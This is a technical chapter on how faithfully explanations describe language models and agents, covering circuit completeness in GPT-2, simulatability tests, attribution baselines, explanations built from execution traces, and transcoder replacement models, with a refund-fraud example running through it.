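The same tests apply to parts inside a model. A circuit is a set of internal parts that researchers propose as the mechanism behind one behaviour. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, looked for the circuit that GPT-2 small, an early language model, uses to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Their circuit consists of attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice,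 others steer attention away from that name, and a third group, the name movers, copies "Mary" to the output.

Let F be the average margin by which the right name outscores the wrong one. Let M be the whole model and C the circuit, which they run with everything else knocked out. They set three criteria:

- Faithfulness requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small.
- Completeness requires |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| to be small for every set K of parts of the circuit.
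- Minimality requires that, for each part v of the circuit, there is some set K whose removal makes v matter. Taking v out of C without K must then change F noticeably.

"Faithfulness" here measures how well the circuit performs when only the circuit is kept, which is narrower than whether the account of the mechanism is true. The completeness criterion covers cases where the model has redundant parts. If a model contains two identical sub-circuits, and either is enough to perform the task, a circuit containing only one of them is faithful. But when researchers remove that sub-circuit from both the circuit and the model, the circuit has nothing left while the model still works, which shows that the circuit was incomplete.

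GPT-2 small has backups of this kind. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once, the margin fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. The researchers added eight of these backup heads to the circuit, which then reproduced 87% of the model's margin (3.10 of 3.56).

"Interpretability in the Wild" tested its circuit for completeness by removing the same set of heads, K, from the circuit and the model, then measuring the difference between the margins by which each favored the right answer. Checking every K was infeasible. Removing random sets and whole classes of heads gave small differences, which suggested that the circuit was complete. A greedy search, which built up K one head at a time to make the difference as large as possible, then found sets with a difference of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original margin. The paper also tested a simpler circuit that left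 out the backup heads and two heads that push against the right answer. This circuit was more faithful than the full one, with a margin within 0.1 of the model's, but random and class-by-class removals showed it to be less complete.

An incomplete account can still be useful. Since the circuit detects repeated names, Wang and colleagues reasoned that repeating both names should make the model more likely to prefer the wrong one. When they inserted "Mary had a good day" into the story, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When they added an extra mention of John instead, the rate was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have found these sentences without the circuit.

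### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Automated tools search for circuits by testing a model's edges, the connections that carry one part's output to another. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, compare two ways to run this test. Noising runs the model on the original text and replaces the signal on an edge with its value from a slightly altered text. Denoising runs the model on the altered text and restores the edge's original signal. In both cases, the tool keeps the edge if the model's output changes.

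In the fraud example, noising corresponds to correcting one fault in the kettle claim, and denoising corresponds to introducing one fault into a faultless claim. With an AND gate, a claim is flagged only if it has both faults, so correcting either one clears it, but introducing one has no effect. With an OR gate, one fault is enough, so introducing either gets the claim flagged, but correcting one has no effect because the other remains. An ADDER gate sums its inputs, so correcting a fault and introducing one both change its output.

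| Gate | Noising, one edge at a time | Denoising, one edge at a time |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Finds both edges | Finds neither |
| OR | Finds neither edge | Finds both |
| ADDER | Finds both edges | Finds both |

Some tools do slightly better because they delete edges as they go. Under noising, the first OR edge tested appears irrelevant, so the tool deletes it, which makes the second edge essential. The search order determines which edge survives.

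Most existing tools use noising and favour small circuits, which together work against completeness. The smallest circuit with the best faithfulness needs only one edge from each OR gate, so a tool that favours fewer edges will drop the backup edges. To measure completeness, Chen, Yang and colleagues remove the whole circuit from the model and measure how far performance falls. This removal test avoids the search over subsets that Wang and colleagues faced.

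Their remedy is to run both noising and denoising and combine the results. Edges that only noising finds belong to AND gates, edges that only denoising finds belong to OR gates, and edges that both find belong to ADDER gates. They tested this on GPT-2 small with three tasks and three search tools, for circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing a combined circuit damaged the model more than removing a noising circuit of the same size.

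The combined method also produced more consistent circuits across repeated searches. On the Mary-and-John task, with one of the tools and circuits of 5,000 edges, two noising circuits differed on average by about 510 more edges than two combined circuits did. The OR gates mostly joined heads with the same function, as one would expect of backups.

The sorting into gates is less reliable than the table suggests. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising one, the method mislabels ADDER edges as AND edges, so Chen, Yang and colleagues give the two circuits equal numbers of edges. They also call the contribution largely theoretical, because the combined circuits are about as faithful as the noising ones. But including backups cannot raise a circuit's score on a keep-only test, so a tie on that test is not evidence against including them.

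### Predicting what the model will do

Simulatability measures how well an explanation helps a reader predict a model's output. Earlier studies often asked readers to predict the output for the same input that was explained, so the explanation could give the answer away. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tests predictions on different inputs instead. In its example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco do not commonly eat pork. The explanation is accurate about Morocco, but it would lead a reader to expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, and GPT-4 answered that it is not.

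In their procedure, a language model writes follow-up questions, and annotators decide whether the explanation implies an answer to each. They discard the questions for which it does not. Two scores then describe the questions that remain:

precision = share of implied answers that match the model's actual answers

generality = 1 − average similarity between two of the questions

On yes-or-no tasks, explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80%, where a coin flip would give 50%. Reasoning the models wrote before answering was not substantially better than explanations they wrote afterwards. Precision did not correlate with how plausible people found an explanation, which supports Jacovi and Goldberg's case for keeping human ratings out of tests of faithfulness. The models are from 2023, so the 80% figure is weak evidence about current ones.

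Precision measures how often an explanation is right when it applies, not how many of the model's decisions it covers. The shop's letter to the kettle buyer implies that a wrong date always leads to a refusal. If half of the claims with wrong dates are in ordinary English, the letter's precision is 50%. If the model instead uses OR and the letter states that a wrong date is enough for a refusal, the letter's precision is 100%, even though the letter leaves out every refusal for odd English. Claims with correct dates do not count against it, because the letter implies nothing about them.

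Generality only partly makes up for this, because it measures how varied the covered questions are, not how much of the model's behaviour they cover. For example, the covered questions may concern claims about kettles, coats and cameras, but all of those claims may have wrong dates. The share of discarded questions is therefore also worth reporting. In the factual task of Chen, Zhong and colleagues, annotators could infer an answer to only 53% to 59% of the questions, depending on which model wrote them, although the questions were meant to be answerable from the explanation.

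A reader can rarely predict the exact words of a long answer, so *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) lets the reader infer a set of possible outputs and counts a prediction as correct if the actual output is in that set. The paper counts a question only if the explanation narrows the set considerably, because a vague explanation that allowed almost any output could otherwise score well.

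Readers can also reach a precision of 80% without getting the information from the explanation. Many people know whether pork belly is hard to find in Morocco, and they may expect a capable model to answer correctly. Suppose that readers who see only the original question and answer correctly predict 78% of the follow-up answers, and readers who also see the explanation predict 80%. The explanation has then prevented 2 of the 22 errors per 100 predictions. If the first group had predicted only 50%, it would have prevented 30 of 50.

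The comparison must use the same questions for readers with and without an explanation, because the questions an explanation settles may be easier than the rest. Chen, Zhong and colleagues ran a different control. They made a model justify the answer it had rejected, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. This shows that the measure detects bad explanations, but it does not show how well readers would have done without any explanation.

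### Inputs unlike anything in training

Keep-only and removal tests can give a model fragments unlike the text it was trained on. If its output changes, this may be because the deleted words mattered or because the remaining text is strange. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection in 2017. They could not find an experiment that separated the effects of unnatural inputs, a faulty model and a faulty attribution method, so they instead chose their method, integrated gradients, by mathematical requirements. This only partly avoids the problem, because integrated gradients also evaluates the model on unnatural inputs, namely blends of the baseline and the input. For text, they recommend a baseline of all zeros, which they acknowledge is not valid text.

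Another response is to replace words or signals instead of deleting them. Wang and colleagues took replacement activations from sentences with the same structure but three random names, so every activation came from an ordinary sentence. However, mixing activations from two ordinary sentences could still produce a combination that no single sentence would. Delaunay tests both deleting words and masking them, noting that deletion preserves natural phrasing, while a placeholder preserves the positions of the other words but may be a symbol that the model never saw in training.

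A third option, which DeYoung and colleagues mention but do not use, is to retrain the model at each level of deletion. This adds the fragments to the training data, but it produces a different model from the one that needs explaining.

Recent evidence suggests that the problem affects scores in practice. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, trained a language model to predict which human rights violations applicants had alleged, then added a training penalty meant to reduce stereotypes. Classification performance did not change, but the sufficiency of the model's SHAP explanations got worse in all five training runs. A control with shuffled word pairs had the same effect, so the stereotypes were not the reason. A sufficiency score cannot show whether SHAP picked less relevant words for the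 new models or those models performed less well on fragments of text.

Simulatability avoids this difficulty because its follow-up questions are ordinary inputs. But it tests only outputs, so it cannot show which internal parts produced them.

### The choice of baseline

Integrated gradients can give different attributions for the same claim if the baseline changes. Suppose the fraud model uses AND, giving a claim one point only if its date is wrong and its English is odd. If the baseline has the right date but equally odd English, the date gets the whole point and the wording gets nothing. If the baseline has the wrong date and ordinary English, the wording gets the whole point. Both attributions satisfy additive completeness.

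This is less arbitrary than it looks, because the two baselines correspond to different questions. The first question is why the shop refused this claim when it would have accepted one in the same English with the right date. For a general-purpose baseline, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an input that has an output near zero and contains no signal. A low output alone is not enough, because someone can imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope so that a classifier's score for "elephant" is zero. If that picture were the baseline, the attributions would partly reflect the alteration.

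One can also average over many baselines. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) defines this version, in which the scores add up to F(x) minus the average output over the baselines. If the four possible combinations of date and wording are equally likely baselines, each fault scores 3/8 under AND, 1/4 under the average and 1/8 under OR, so the scores now distinguish these three functions. They still do not identify the mechanism, because the function ¾(x₁ + x₂) − ½, which has no interaction between the faults, gives the same scores as AND. The method also requires choosing how likely each baseline is.

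Circuit scores depend on a baseline too, namely the altered text. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, uses the formula

F(k) = (Y(circuit) − Y(altered)) / (Y(original) − Y(altered))

where Y is the model's preference for the right name and the circuit contains the k highest-scoring edges. The altered text swaps the two names. Suppose that the swap exactly reverses the preference, from 3 to −3. A circuit with no preference at all then scores 50%, and a score of 70% means a preference of 1.2, which is only 40% of the original. If the altered text had contained unrelated names and produced no preference either way, the same circuit would have scored 40%.

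### When measures disagree

Different measures often rank explanations differently. In the film reviews that DeYoung and colleagues used, gradients scored better than attention on comprehensiveness (0.142 against 0.129, where higher is better) but worse on sufficiency (0.112 against 0.097, where lower is better). Some disagreement is informative, because the measures test different properties. For example, an engineer would recognise a redundant cause from a good sufficiency score combined with a poor comprehensiveness score.

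Combining the measures into one score loses this information. For the explanation that cites only the date, averaging comprehensiveness with 1 − sufficiency gives ½ for AND, OR and the average function, so the three mechanisms are again indistinguishable. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* likewise concludes that no single metric is enough across all tasks and uses.

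Other disagreements arise within one measure and are harder to defend. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests GPT-2 circuits on variants of the Mary-and-John task. A circuit found on sentences about two people had a faithfulness score of 0.07 on those sentences, −0.41 on sentences with filler and −0.62 on sentences about three people. A circuit found on the sentences with filler scored 0.33 on the two-person sentences, well above the 0.07 scored by the circuit found on them. A faithfulness score therefore describes a circuit on a particular set of sentences and may not carry over to the task in general.

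The required level of faithfulness can also change which of two models needs fewer edges. Elimadi trained two copies of GPT-2 small, one normally and one on inputs altered to mislead it, and counted how many of its 32,491 edges each model needed to reach a given score on the Mary-and-John task.

| Required faithfulness | Edges, normal training | Edges, training on misleading inputs |
|---|---|---|
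| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

At 70%, the normally trained model appears to have the simpler mechanism, but at 95% it needs eight times as many edges as the other model. Elimadi does not count circuits below 85% as faithful, which removes the reversal, but the 85% cut-off is also a choice of tolerance.

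## Explaining an agent from its execution record

An execution record is the stored sequence of what an agent received, decided, called and returned. How much it can explain depends on how the agent decides. If people wrote the decision procedure as rules, the record and the rules together show why each step followed from the one before. If a language model decides, the record shows the model's inputs and outputs, but not why those inputs led to those outputs.

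### Tracing a decision back through rules

For decades, researchers have built agents that explain their own decisions. In *Agents That Learn to Explain Themselves* (1994), Johnson described an artificial fighter pilot that restored the situation in which it had made a decision and replayed the decision with changes to find out which factors had led to it.

Gwendolen is a programming language for agents that act on beliefs, goals and intentions. Beliefs are statements the agent stores as true, though they may be wrong, and intentions are plans it has started to carry out. The programmer writes each plan in advance as a triggering event, a condition called a guard, and a list of things to do. *The “Why did you do that?” Button*, by Koeman, Dennis and colleagues, presents a prototype that answers users' why-questions about these agents.

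A Gwendolen program repeats a cycle in which it picks an intention, lists the plans that apply, chooses one, carries out the next item and updates its beliefs from its surroundings. The prototype logs these steps as they happen. It records only changes to the agent's state, because saving the full state every time would slow execution. A program can use these changes to reconstruct the state at any moment.

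Suppose the refund shop used two Gwendolen plans instead of its first language model. One refuses a claim if the date is wrong, and the other, listed below it, pays any claim. For a claim with a wrong date, a simplified log would contain these events:

1. A claim arrives, and the program creates an intention to deal with it.
2. The guard "the date is wrong" succeeds. The plan to pay has no guard, so it applies too.
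3. The program generates a set of two applicable plans.
4. It selects the plan to refuse.
5. It executes the refusal.

The software explains the refusal by working backwards through the log. The program refused because it had selected a plan to refuse, and it selected that plan because a claim had arrived and the date was wrong. If the customer asks why the shop did not pay, the log shows that paying was also an option. The program chose to refuse because that plan was listed before the plan to pay, and Gwendolen by default takes the first applicable plan in the programmer's order.

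Agents often work on several intentions at once, so neighbouring entries in the log may concern different claims. Koeman and colleagues number each intention so that an explanation can follow a single one. For end users, they also leave out some events and use a dictionary to replace logical terms with everyday phrases.

An answer of this kind is faithful, because the rules it cites produced the behaviour, but it can still be incomplete. Suppose a third plan refuses claims that lack a photograph, and this claim lacks one. The explanation would name only the date, because that was the path the program took, but correcting the date would not get the customer her refund.

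### Searching for what would have changed the decision

*Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) looks for changes that would have led to a different decision. A behaviour tree is a common way to control robots. A signal passes from the top down to the leaves, which check conditions or carry out actions and return success, failure or "still running". Some branches run their leaves from left to right until one fails, and others until one succeeds.

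The method has four steps:

1. While the robot runs, software records every change in the robot's situation, along with the result and action of each part of the tree.
2. An algorithm turns the tree into a causal model, with variables for whether each part ran, what it returned and which action it chose. The designer adds which facts each part reads or changes, and how those facts affect one another.
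3. A user asks why the robot did A and not B.
4. The software restores the recorded values and changes one earlier variable at a time to see whether B follows. If no single change works, it tries pairs, then larger groups up to a limit.

In one example, a robot running a memory exercise ends it after a wrong answer instead of repeating the sequence. The explanation is that the user's frustration was 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that the robot would have repeated the sequence if it had been 0.7 or lower.

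For the claim with a wrong date and no photograph, correcting either fault alone changes nothing, so one-at-a-time tests miss this kind of redundant cause. The search would try both corrections together and report both faults. But it stops at the smallest number of changes that works, and it may change intermediate results. If the tree has a variable for "all checks passed", the search could stop after setting it to true, which is a single change. The customer would learn only that the checks failed, and would have to ask a follow-up question to find out about the date and the photograph.

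The search can also find only causes that the model contains. If the designer forgets to include the fact that one part of the tree changes a certain variable, no explanation will trace an effect through that change. The method assumes that the same situation always leads to the same decision.

To test the method, Love and colleagues ran each tree twice, changing one starting condition between runs, and asked why the behaviour first diverged. An explanation passed if it included the changed condition. With randomly generated trees, 687 of 1,800 pairs of runs diverged, and every explanation passed. Explanations also passed for all 196 diverging pairs from a simulated version of the memory exercise, which had a tree of 33 parts and 26 variables describing the situation.

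These perfect scores mainly show that the software works as designed. The causal model contained the same rules as the simulation, so changing the condition back should restore the original behaviour, but a real robot's designer may get those rules wrong. The method also gave an average of nearly ten explanations per question in the memory exercise, and as many as 37, so somebody would still have to choose which to show the user.

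### Comparison with a language-model explainer

Love and colleagues gave the same task to two language models, phi4 with 14 billion parameters and a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion. The prompt described the exercise, the tree and the causal assumptions, and it included the full record and examples of correct explanations. One version of the prompt asked for a single reason, and the other asked for several reasons and, for each, what would have happened otherwise.

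| Explainer | Recovered the changed condition | Runs that cited a variable that does not exist | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual search | 100% | None | 0.5 seconds |
| phi4, one reason | 6% | 188 of 190 | 2.3 seconds |
| phi4, several reasons | 20% | 161 of 195 | 4.3 seconds |
| DeepSeek-R1, one reason | 45% | 8 of 195 | 14.3 seconds |
| DeepSeek-R1, several reasons | 53% | 31 of 179 | 23.8 seconds |

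Some invented variables were near misses, such as "UserEngagementLevel" for "UserEngagement". Others, such as "CompletionStatus", matched nothing in the robot.

The main score favours the search, which returns every valid reason of the smallest size. A language model limited to one reason can give a valid one and still miss the condition the researchers changed. Love and colleagues therefore also checked whether the reasons were valid, and DeepSeek-R1's single reason was valid 59% of the time.

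Both models were small enough to run on one computer, and larger or newer ones would probably do better. Love and colleagues acknowledge that dividing the work among several language models might help too, though they expect the models would still invent details. They suggest using language models to turn a user's question into a formal query and to put the finished explanation into words, while the search identifies the reasons.

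### When a language model makes the decision

The execution record of a language-model agent usually contains the prompts, the model's outputs, the tools it called and the results they returned, often with times and identification numbers. It may also contain reasoning that the model wrote, though this text may not be trustworthy. It normally leaves out the model's activations and the probabilities of outputs the model did not choose. If the record also leaves out the exact model version and settings, nobody can reliably rerun the decision.

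Suppose the refund shop extends its log to cover everything from the claim form to the final letter. An engineer can then follow the whole chain and explain the fixed program and the refusal rule by reading their code. For the verdict, she has only the input and output text. The log now includes the customer's odd English along with everything else in the claim, but nothing in it shows that the wording affected the verdict.

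The method for behaviour trees could help here, because it only requires running a part of the tree on changed inputs, not knowing how that part decides. The engineer could treat the language model as one such part and rerun it with the date corrected or the awkward English rewritten. She would then find that both faults were necessary.

Two difficulties arise here that did not arise with the robots. A behaviour tree comes with a list of variables, but here somebody has to think of "odd English" as a possible cause and find a way to change it without changing the content of the claim. A language model may also give different outputs for the same input, so the engineer would have to run the model many times on each version and compare how often it flags the claim.

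### Attribution and trace-based diagnosis

*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compares attribution with trace-based diagnosis, which searches an agent's execution record for specific kinds of mistake.

The first test used ordinary classifiers that sorted job advertisements into IT and other jobs. For a simple model based on word frequencies, attribution ranked the words in much the same order after slight changes to the text, with a rank correlation of 0.86 (1 would mean an identical order). For a small neural network, the correlation was 0.61.

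They then collected records from agents on two benchmarks, one with 50 customer-service tasks for an airline and the other with 33 tasks that require searching the web. GPT-5 read each record and marked whether the agent had broken any of six rules, such as choosing suitable tools, sticking to a plan and keeping track of the current situation. It did not see whether the agent had succeeded.

On the airline tasks, losing track of the situation was the clearest sign of failure. GPT-5 found it in 52.6% of failed runs and 19.4% of successful ones. Runs with this mistake succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for runs without it. (These percentages fit 19 failures and 31 successes, although the paper elsewhere reports 22 and 28.) Failure to notice and recover from errors was equally common in failed and successful runs, and incorrect tool calls were more common in successful ones. Chaduvula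 and colleagues suggest that agents can often recover from a bad call, or that the agents making these calls were attempting more complex work.

The web results are much weaker, because only two of the 33 runs succeeded. GPT-5 marked a poor choice of tool in 15 of the 31 failures and in neither success, and the paper treats this as a decisive kind of mistake. But even if the marks were unrelated to success, there would be about a 29% chance that neither successful run was marked.

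To compare this with attribution, Chaduvula and colleagues trained a small model to predict success on the airline tasks from GPT-5's six marks, then applied the attribution method SHAP to its predictions. Keeping to the user's intent had the highest average SHAP score (0.473), followed by keeping track of the situation (0.422) and correct tool calls (0.415). They conclude that attribution can summarise what matters across many runs but cannot locate the failure in a particular run.

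The experiment does not establish that conclusion for attribution in general, because SHAP was applied to the small model that predicted success, not to the language model that ran the agent. The small model's inputs were six marks per run, with no information about individual steps, so SHAP could not have identified a step. A fairer comparison would apply attribution to the language model when it chose a wrong action and test whether the words with the highest scores affected that choice.

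Chaduvula and colleagues largely acknowledge the limits of these diagnoses. A single language model assigned the marks, and they show which mistakes tend to accompany failure, not what caused it. The agent still succeeded in six of the 16 airline runs in which it lost track of the situation. A diagnosis that an agent used an outdated booking date would help a developer find the faulty step, but it would not explain why the model relied on that date when the correct one was also in its prompt.

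### Turning a trace into a report

Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, add a layer between the record and the final text. Their software divides the user's request into separate requirements. At each step of the record, it asks three questions about each requirement:

- Does the agent's next action treat the requirement as settled?
- Do the agent's own notes or the instructions it gave to a tool contain evidence for it?
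- Does anything that a tool returned contain evidence for it?

Suppose a user asks when the director of a film died. The agent searches for the film, finds the director's name and then searches for her. In the second search, the agent assumes it knows who the director is, and the first search result supports this. If the agent then answers "1987" without having found a date, the report marks the date requirement as "ungrounded". The report also marks the opposite mistake, where the agent has found the answer but continues as though it had not.

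A language model proposes answers to the three questions and must cite the entries that support them. Ordinary code then rejects citations to entries that do not exist or are of the wrong type, and works out the labels. Another call to the language model turns the resulting report into prose, with instructions to use only that report.

Vineis and colleagues applied their method to 548 records of agents answering questions, many of which required web searches, documents or calculations. They compared it with two simpler methods that used the same language model. In one, the model filled in the whole report in a single attempt, and in the other, it read the record and wrote the explanation directly.

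For 32 of the records, a human annotator prepared a reference report. The score was the share of requirements in the reference, counted at every step, that a generated report got entirely right. Reports from the full method scored 0.816 on average, against 0.061 for those the model wrote in one attempt. A single wrong label or piece of evidence made the whole entry wrong, so the gap partly reflects how hard it is to fill in a complicated form without a mistake. A model could understand a record fairly well and still score close to zero.

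The ratings of the final explanations are more relevant to users. Human evaluators agreed that 73% of the explanations written directly from the record covered everything essential, but judged 46% of them outright unfaithful to it. As in the earlier studies of people's ratings, an explanation could seem complete without being accurate. Evaluators gave a positive overall rating to 97% of the explanations produced with the full method, compared with 31% of those written directly from the record.

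When the language model wrote the report in one attempt, evaluators considered 90% of the resulting prose explanations faithful to the report, but only 48% covered everything essential. With reports from the full method, 94% covered everything essential. The final step, which turned the reports into prose, mostly worked in both cases, and the problem was in the one-attempt reports. A developer who compared only the prose with the report would have missed this.

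Automatic checking was not a good substitute for human evaluators in judging completeness. A second language model rated the same explanations and recognised only nine of the 25 that people had found incomplete. It did better on faithfulness. When it compared explanations with reports from the full method, it caught 14 of the 16 that people had judged unfaithful to the record.

Vineis and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only question-answering tasks, that the human evaluation was small and that the method can explain only what the agent logged. They use "faithful" to mean true to the record, which is a weaker standard than true to how the model reached its decision. In the film example, the report would label the answer "externally grounded" if a search result had contained the date. But the model might have produced the date from its training instead of the search result. An engineer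 could test this by changing the date in the search result and seeing whether the answer changed.

The refund agent would pass this kind of check. Suppose one requirement is to compare the claim with the carrier's record. The record shows a mismatch, the model cites it, and the agent then refuses the claim. All three answers are "yes", so the report would mark the requirement as fully grounded. The report would not mention the customer's English, because the method looks for evidence that supports the agent's actions, not for other factors that influenced them.

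### Agents with a knowledge-based core

*Explaining Explaining* (2024) argues for building agents around a knowledge-based core of explicit facts and rules, because only such agents can explain themselves. It holds that systems based on machine learning cannot, since nobody can tell from their inner workings why they did something. Machine learning may supply the agent with data, but the core makes the decisions. The paper illustrates the idea with simulated robots that search for an object together.

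The Gwendolen and behaviour-tree examples support part of this position. Their explanations can include the actual rules behind a decision, which no record of a language model can provide. But when a rule depends on a learned component's output, the explanation must either stop at that output or use another method to explain it.

*Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that inspects the metal cases of computer drives for damage, using a camera and a learned defect detector. When the detector's confidence is below a threshold, the robot leaves the case for a person to inspect. The explanations compare different runs of this task, for instance to tell a user why one was better than another.

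The robot stores facts about each run in an ontology, which is a formal vocabulary of things and relations with rules for drawing conclusions. It records the number of inspections, the duration, and the number of times the robot was unsure, which it treats as the run's cost. One rule infers that a run was cheaper than another if its cost was lower. Another rule classifies a run as typical if all three values fall within the narrowest ranges that contain at least 68% of the recorded runs. An existing algorithm turns these facts into a long text, and a language model with 20 billion parameters shortens it.

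Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues recorded 18 runs and generated explanations for all 153 possible pairs. At the most detailed level, the language model cut the average length from 1,789 words to 132 and raised the score on a standard test of reading ease from 48 to 85. In one case, however, it only reduced 4,876 words to 941, and the result was harder to read than the original.

They also report that the shortened texts kept the meaning of the originals, with an average similarity of 0.79 out of 1 at that level. But this measure only compares how often words occur and ignores their order, so "Plan X is cheaper than Plan Y" and "Plan Y is cheaper than Plan X" would count as identical. The result cannot show that the language model preserved the ontology's conclusions. The study also did not test the explanations on users.

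In one of their examples, Plan X has a cost of 0 and Plan Y has a cost of 3. The explanation is correct that X has the lower cost, since the robot was never unsure in X and was unsure three times in Y. A user who asks why it was unsure can't get an answer from the ontology. Those cases may have had scratches or reflections, but that information is in the images and the detector. The researchers also varied the confidence threshold between runs to produce different results, and a higher threshold makes the robot unsure more often. The threshold is not among the three properties that describe a run, so an explanation based on explicit knowledge can omit even a cause that a person set by hand.

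How much this matters depends on which part of the system makes the important decision. If a worker wants to know why the robot handed her a case, "the detector's confidence was below the threshold" may be all she needs. The refund agent's refusal rule helps the customer much less, because she wants to know why the model flagged her claim.

The claim that only knowledge-based agents can explain themselves is therefore too strong if it means that learned components cannot be explained faithfully. The engineer who reran the fraud model found two causes of the refusal without reading any rules. But she had to run experiments to find them, and the two causes did not give her the model's whole decision procedure.

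## Explanations built from a model's internal features

To learn how the fraud model computes its output, the engineer has to look at its activations, but few of the numbers in them are meaningful on their own. Researchers therefore rewrite activations as features, work out how the features affect one another, draw the result as a diagram and name its parts. Each step loses some information, which is easiest to see by following a single prompt.

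A language model given the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" may continue with "Austin". The prompt doesn't mention Texas, so it is unclear from the answer alone whether the model identifies the state before naming the capital. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses this prompt to study two-step reasoning in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) uses the same prompt on Gemma-2-2B, a smaller model, and measures how much of the computation the finished diagram covers.

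### Features and error terms

In each layer of a language model, attention moves information between positions in the text, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately.

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large stock, then tries to rebuild the activation from them. "Sparse" means that nearly all the features are zero on any given input. A transcoder has a similar structure, but it takes the input of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output, so it imitates a step of the computation. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, define it with two equations:

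z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

h′ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here h is the MLP's input, z lists how active each feature is, and h′ is the predicted output. The function f can be as simple as setting negative numbers to zero, and training determines the values of W and b. Each feature has its own column in W_dec, the direction it adds to the output when active.

The prediction, h′, never matches the MLP's real output exactly, and the difference between them is the error term. No feature accounts for this list of numbers, so nobody can name what it contains.

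The usual measure of this first loss is variance explained, the share of the variation in activations that the features reproduce. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show that it can be badly misleading. In the middle layers of the models they studied, 70% to 99.9% of the variation lies along a single direction, because a few numbers in the activations are enormous. An autoencoder that gets this direction right will score well even if it does poorly on everything else. If w is the share of variation along the dominant direction, then approximately

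unexplained share of the rest = reported unexplained share / (1 − w)

When the dominant direction holds 99.9% of the variance (w = 0.999), a reported error of 0.03% means that 30% of the remaining variance is missing. Delisle and Tan found a similar result in Qwen-2.5-7B, where their autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

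The same direction also affects which features look important. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the model's predictions got worse when they removed each one, then checked whether the top 50 had counterparts in a second autoencoder trained from a different random start. Across five models, the average number without a counterpart ranged from 43.5 to 48, compared with 19 to 27 for 50 features picked at random.

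This happens because an autoencoder can rebuild the dominant direction from one feature, or from many that each point partly along it, as long as their other components cancel out. Each training run finds a different set. Removing one feature from the set leaves some of those components uncancelled and damages the model's predictions, so the feature looks important. An explanation of one of these models built from its most important features would mostly describe chance results of training.

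To address this, Delisle and Tan subtract the dominant direction before training and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 features then recurred, but only 44% to 68% of all features did. The problem also varies between models. In Gemma-2-2B, 87% of the top 50 recurred without any correction. However, Delisle and Tan tested sparse autoencoders rather than the transcoders behind the Dallas diagram.

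### Why the replacement model matches the original

A replacement model is the original model with transcoders in place of its MLPs. *Circuit Tracing* (2025), by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, uses a replacement model to diagram a language model's computation. It relies on a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature can contribute to the outputs of several layers.

Errors in the early layers would change what the later layers receive, so researchers build a local replacement model for one prompt:

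1. They run the original model on the prompt and save its attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on the others. They also save the scaling factors that the model uses to keep its activations in a normal range.
2. They replace each MLP with its transcoder and add the error term from that run.
3. They hold the attention patterns and scaling factors at their saved values.

On that prompt, the local model gives the same output as the original, apart from rounding. This match is guaranteed because the error terms correct whatever the transcoder gets wrong. Suppose one number in an MLP's output is 10 and the transcoder predicts 7. The error term is 3, and adding it gives 10. If the transcoder predicted 0, the error term would be 10 and the total would still be right. The outputs would therefore match even if the transcoder had learned nothing.

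Freezing attention and scaling makes the effects between features linear, as long as the same features stay active, so a program can calculate exactly how much each feature adds to another. These amounts hold only for the prompt being analyzed, because another prompt would produce different attention patterns and errors.

A harder test leaves out the error terms. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) ran this test on FLUX.1[schnell], a model that turns random noise into a picture in four steps. They replaced 32 MLPs, two in each of 16 layers. On 512 prompts, they then used cosine similarity to compare the modified model's internal representation of the finished picture with the original's. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, with 1 for a perfect match.

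| Version | Error terms | Attention | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local replacement at one of the four steps | Added back | Frozen | 0.985 to 1.000 |
| Full replacement | Left out | Recomputed | 0.784 |

By the end of training, individual transcoders missed between 0.1% and 1.1% of the variance in the part of the model that handles text, and between 4% and 30% in the part that handles the image. Together, their errors changed textures, small objects and sharp edges, but the pictures kept their overall composition. The bounds on stacked error described earlier give only a worst case, so Mazur and colleagues had to run the whole replacement to find the actual effect.

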